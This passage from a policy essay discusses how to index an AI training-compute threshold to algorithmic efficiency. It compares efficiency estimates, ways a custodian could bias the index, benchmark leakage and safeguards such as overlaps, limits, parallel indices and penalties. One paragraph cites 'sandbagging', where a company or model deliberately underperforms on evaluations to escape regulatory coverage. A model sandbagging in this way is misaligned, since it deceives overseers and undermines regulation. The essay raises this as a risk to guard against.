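Because $k$ is in an exponent, small differences in $k$ have large effects. The first Llama generation alone gives 5x, Llama 2 gives 4x and Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. They also get 9x if they follow the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones. Google DeepMind, which develops AI models, paid for the study and employs two of its five authors.

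They excluded distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of a larger model and so need less training compute. A developer who only wants to match an older model can use distillation, copy published methods and buy better data. Researchers call the resulting fall in compute "catch-up" progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has estimated it at 16x to 60x a year. An index that records the least compute anyone uses to match a base-year model would measure catch-up, so the highest estimates may be closest to what it would show.

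*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses new experiments instead of past results to compare how much compute older and newer methods need to train small models to the same error. Most individual improvements saved less than half the compute. Their gains also overlapped, so improvements that would have multiplied to a 21.7x efficiency gain if they were independent gave only 7.9x together.

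The large gains depended on scale. Replacing the LSTM, the standard language model design before 2017, with the Transformer, which nearly all current models use, cut the compute needed by 7.9x at an easy performance level and 29x at a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the saving is about 350x. Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360x between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1x a year, of which only 2.6x is independent of scale. Their largest models had 29 million parameters, so the bigger figures rest on a long extrapolation. An earlier version of the paper apparently gave a total of 6,930x, since other researchers still quote that number.

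They also show that the rate depends on what the researcher compares new models with. Suppose developers train ever larger Transformers of one modern type. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs widens with size. But the same models are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so a researcher using that comparison would find no growth.

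In October 2026 the economist Karthik Tadepalli pooled four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* to study whether AI research could accelerate itself. His central rate is 2.5x a year, with a 95% range of about 1.5x to 7.5x. He gives half the weight to an estimate based on the falling price of running models, which suits his question but provides little information about training. He splits the other half equally among the 2024 language-model estimate, a similar one for image recognition, and the scale-independent part of Gundlach and colleagues' gains.

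| Estimate | Rate a year | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x | Pre-training compute for equal performance |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all gains | 2.1x | – | Old and new methods, extrapolated to 2023 compute |
| Gundlach and colleagues, scale-independent gains | 1.1x | – | Only improvements that help equally at every size |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 1x–50x | Most capable models at each date |
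| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 9x | 3x–40x | Models with the best methods at each date |
| MIRI | – | 16x–60x | Catch-up with a level already reached |
| Tadepalli | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x | Weighted average of four estimates |

### How far an honest choice can move the threshold

If the index grows 3x a year, the indexing rule lowers a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. At 6x a year the threshold falls to 4.6 × 10^23, and at 16x to 2.4 × 10^22. The threshold at 3x is 8 times the one at 6x and about 150 times the one at 16x.

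A crude lie has a much smaller effect. In the earlier example, a custodian who reported 2.5x when the truth was 3x left the threshold at 1.7 times its correct level after three years. A custodian could publish 2.5x without lying, since it is Tadepalli's central estimate.

A government could raise the threshold by appointing experts who trust small laboratory comparisons, or lower it by appointing experts who study catch-up. The experts would report what they believed. Unlike Graciela Bevacqua in Argentina, the staff would have no improper order to reveal, and investigators would find no altered figures in the e-mails.

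Even one technical decision can change the threshold more than the lie does. If Ho and colleagues had left out Llama 3.1, their rate would have been between 4x and 5x. At 4.5x, the threshold after three years is 2.4 times as high as at 6x. Dropping the price-based estimate from Tadepalli's pool, which would be reasonable for a law about training compute, lowers his rate to just under 2x and roughly doubles the threshold.

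### How the index would differ from prices and deficits

Anyone can read a price in a shop, but only the developer and perhaps its cloud provider know how much compute went into a model. Ho and colleagues could estimate their slope, $k$, only from models whose training compute was known. They depended on a single company, Meta, for those figures and could not have estimated $k$ if it had published less.

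The law would also not cover the models that matter most to the index. The custodian is looking for the model that reaches the old performance level with the least compute, and that model normally falls below the threshold, so its developer has no duty to notify anyone. The custodian would have to rely on voluntary reports, or the law would have to require compute reports from the small developers the threshold is meant to spare.

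Those developers have commercial reasons for secrecy. Heim and Koessler warn that publishing efficiency data could reveal a company's technical progress to competitors. An indexed threshold adds a legal reason to keep efficiency gains secret. According to Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an opinion essay, any compute threshold gives developers one more incentive to use less compute. A developer that finds a more efficient method can stay below a fixed threshold for good, but it can stay below an indexed one only until the custodian learns of the method and lowers the threshold for everyone.

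Developers could also influence the test results. Heim and Koessler describe "sandbagging", in which a company or model deliberately does badly on an evaluation. If sandbagging leaves an efficient model just short of the reference score, the model doesn't count, and the index stays lower than it should.

AI tests need replacing much sooner than the products in a price index's basket. Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath set of mathematics problems in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, Epoch declared the tier saturated after a model had scored about 98%. In June 2026, it had published a corrected version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

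OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the public software test, in February 2026. It found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. Ho and colleagues used both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified in their 2025 estimate.

Once answers leak into training data, a small model can reach the reference score by memory, which makes progress look faster than it is. A faulty answer key lowers scores, and correcting it raises them, even for models that have not changed. After a correction, the custodian would have to retest the old models, which requires having kept copies. For models available only through a company's servers, it would need the company's cooperation.

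Eurostat could focus on finding hidden spending because governments mostly wanted to report low deficits. An efficiency index can face pressure to raise or lower it, and a government's preference may change after an election, so the safeguards have to catch both overstatement and understatement.

### Deciding the method before the first figure

The law can limit the choice of method by stating what the threshold is for. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) recommend a "purpose clause" that sets out a law's intended scope and the limits of future updates. Here the clause could define the aim as continuing to cover models at least as capable as those that 10^26 FLOP could train in the base year. A developer or a public-interest group could then challenge a new method that plainly moved the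 threshold away from that aim.

The custodian would also have to decide whether to count distilled models, at what compute level to measure efficiency, and whether to include compute used to generate training data. The estimates above differ on these questions. The custodian should publish its decisions and its computer code before it calculates anything, although this makes early mistakes hard to correct. A custodian writing rules in 2024 could reasonably have considered only pre-training, and would have missed much of what developers later gained from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts.

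That is why *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, recommends that lawmakers provide for replacing a threshold's metric as well as updating its value. An efficiency index needs the same provision. A review every three years, on a date fixed in the law, would allow changes without letting a minister choose the timing.

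The custodian should also measure efficiency directly against the base year each time instead of multiplying yearly rates together, so that a false figure for one year stops distorting the index at the next honest measurement. This works only as long as developers still train models near the base year's performance level or the custodian pays for such training.

### Changing tests with an overlap

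Sooner or later the custodian has to replace its tests. A rebasing rule could require it to run the old and new tests side by side for two years, publish both series, and then join them on a date announced in advance:

$$A_t = A_s \times \frac{N_t}{N_s}$$

$A_s$ is the index on the old tests in the year of the switch, $s$, and $N_t / N_s$ is the progress since then, measured on the new tests. Earlier thresholds do not change, so no developer gains or loses duties for a past year. In the example where changing tests produced three defensible values, 27, 21.6 and 13.8, this rule gives 21.6, and the choice is settled before anyone knows which value suits the government.

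The overlap costs money because everything runs twice, and it keeps worn-out tests in use. If leaked answers make the old tests show efficiency rising 4x a year when it is really rising 3x, using them for two more years makes the threshold 1.8 times too low. The error then stays in the joined series permanently, because the rule doesn't revise the old level. The law could allow the level to be corrected once, at the scheduled review and with a year's notice, but that would give the government one more decision to influence.

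### Limits on yearly change

Arnold and Bernardo point out that limiting how far updates can go reduces both surprise for companies and overreach by agencies. An index law could set a minimum and a maximum yearly change. Suppose the published index must rise by between 2x and 4x a year, and true progress is 3x a year. The correct threshold after three years is then 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Rate the custodian reports | Threshold without limits | Threshold with limits |
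|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1.0 × 10^26 (27 times too high) | 1.3 × 10^25 (3.4 times too high) |
| 2.5x | 6.4 × 10^24 (1.7 times too high) | 6.4 × 10^24 (1.7 times too high) |
| 16x | 2.4 × 10^22 (152 times too low) | 1.6 × 10^24 (2.4 times too low) |

The limits rule out extreme figures but not plausible false ones. They also distort an honest index when progress is unusually fast. If the true rate is 6x a year and the custodian can report only 4x, the threshold will be 3.4 times too high after three years. At 16x a year, it would be 64 times too high. Legislators can choose sensible limits only if they already have a fair idea of the true rate.

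They must also decide what happens to the excess. If the custodian carries it over, the threshold eventually reflects a real burst of progress, but also a false one. After a single false report of 16x, followed by honest reports of 3x a year, the threshold in the third year is 2.4 times too low with the carry-over and 1.3 times too low without it. Dropping the excess is probably better if the custodian also remeasures the total at each scheduled review, which would show a real burst.

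A report that hits a limit should lead to an inquiry but not an accusation. Ho and colleagues tested, on simulated data, whether their method could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of capability gains. It usually detected the doubling within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which the pace did not change.

### Ranges and secret tests

The custodian should publish a range with every figure, so that readers can tell a real change from noise. At present the range would be very wide. Tadepalli's range, applied for three years from 10^26 FLOP, allows any threshold between about 2.8 × 10^25 and 2.3 × 10^23, a factor of about 120. A wide range would also help a dishonest custodian defend a manipulated figure, because almost any number lies inside it. The law would have to specify which point in the range sets the threshold. The middle is the natural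 choice. Using the low estimate of progress would set a higher threshold, which would spare developers but miss more of the models the law is meant to cover.

Held-out tests protect against memorised answers, but outsiders can't check them, which is the problem with CAISI's private software test. Making the secrecy temporary would partly solve this. Each year the custodian could retire a fifth of its questions and publish them with every model's answers. Before testing began, it could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full set, a short code that changes if anyone alters the questions. Outsiders could later confirm that the published questions were the ones it had used.

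The custodian would have to write difficult new questions every year and pay experts to check them. FrontierMath's errors show that even specialists make many mistakes in this work. The custodian could avoid question sets by using loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Heim and Koessler note that loss improves more smoothly with compute and is harder to game. But it is less directly tied to what a model can do in practice, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that it depends on the text used to measure it.

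### A second index

Parallel indices were the best way to detect false figures in Argentina and China, though they seldom led to corrections. An AI efficiency index would need a parallel index from the beginning, with money that the custodian's own ministry can't cut. Ten years of funding paid in advance would meet this need. A grant from another government would too, but that government might have its own view of where the threshold should be.

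A university group could afford only small training runs, since a single run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy about 5,300 A100 processors for a week at full speed. Small runs miss the gains that appear only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a gain of 3,360x for 2023, but the small-scale gains they could measure or find in the literature came to less than 100x. An honest second index built this way would therefore come out low every year, and a custodian who understated progress could cite it as support.

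The second body would need confidential access to the same compute reports as the custodian. It could publish two series, one that follows the custodian's method exactly and one that uses its own. A difference between the first series and the custodian's index would suggest an error or tampering, and a comparison of the two series would show how much the method affects the result. Reports that a developer had falsified would still mislead both bodies.

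The law should attach a consequence to the gap, for example by requiring a public explanation within three months once the first series differs from the official index by a factor of two. If the index reports gains of 2.5x a year and the true gains are 3x, the gap reaches that size only in the fourth year. A trigger of 1.5 would catch it in the third year but would also cause more needless inquiries, so the right level depends on how closely two honest teams can reproduce each other's work.

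### Penalties and the people who do the work

A developer that overstates its compute helps every company near the threshold, so the total gain from one false report may far exceed the filer's own benefit. The EU's fines of about 1% to 2% of the misreported amount would be a poor model. A penalty tied to the developer's revenue would deter false reports better, and auditors could check the figures against cloud providers' records.

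When reports are voluntary, a developer can avoid the risk of heavy penalties by sending nothing, so such penalties make sense only alongside a duty to report. The law should also fine a developer much less if it corrects its own mistake before anyone asks, since honest errors will be common.

In most of the older cases, insiders or their messages identified who had changed the numbers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, and an index law would need to protect the custodian's staff too. Protected staff can make malicious or mistaken complaints, and somebody has to investigate those.

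A fixed term for the head of the office is easy to introduce but offers limited protection. Erika McEntarfer had a four-year term at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the president dismissed her anyway. The term would help more if only a court or a parliamentary supermajority could end it early, for stated misconduct. That would also make an incompetent head hard to remove, which is a reason to limit the head to a single term of five or six years. A head who can't be reappointed also has less reason to please the minister.

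### An automatic threshold or an advisory index

Legislators could let the index move the threshold automatically, or have the custodian publish it as advice to a regulator. An automatic rule removes the delay in updating the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo expect any fixed threshold to go out of date, and they note that the final draft of SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, provided for no updating except an adjustment for inflation. The European Commission has the power and duty to update its threshold but no deadline, and it hasn't changed the figure. An automatic rule can also give companies a year's notice of the next threshold, which matters when they plan large training runs.

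Heim and Koessler's advice points the other way. They considered "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training compute for algorithmic efficiency, and concluded in 2024 that regulators shouldn't use it yet. Their objection applies to an indexed threshold too, because the two are the same test written differently:

$$F > \frac{T_0}{A_t} \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad F \times A_t > T_0$$

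On the left, the custodian lowers the threshold, and on the right it scales up the model's compute $F$. Either way, the result depends on $A_t$. Heim and Koessler objected that researchers hadn't agreed on which performance measure to use or when in a model's development to apply it, and that outsiders lacked the access to check. They hoped better methods might one day make effective compute the "GDP per capita" of AI performance.

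Current estimates of the yearly rate are too far apart for that. To keep the threshold within a factor of two after three years, the custodian must know the rate to within a factor of $2^{1/3}$, or about 1.26. If the true rate is 3x, any figure from 2.4x to 3.8x will do. The central estimates are 2.1x from Gundlach and colleagues and 6x from Ho and colleagues, and catch-up estimates are higher still.

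An automatic rule also raises the reward for tampering, since changing one number changes what the law requires. An advisory index offers a smaller reward, but the World Bank's managers altered its ranking even though the ranking had no automatic legal effect. A regulator that treats the index as advice can consider things it leaves out, such as the burden on start-ups or improved defences against misuse. But the regulator can also ignore the index without explaining why, in which case even an accurate index has no effect.

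For now, a third arrangement seems better. The custodian publishes a proposed threshold on a fixed date, and it takes effect after 90 days unless the regulator rejects it in writing, giving reasons and a figure of its own. The regulator could reject the threshold every year, but each rejection would be public and open to challenge in court. Because the regulator could override the threshold openly, there would be less reason to tamper with the index. The legislature could make the rule fully automatic once estimates from independent teams using the same definition had agreed to within a factor of 1.26 for several years in a row.
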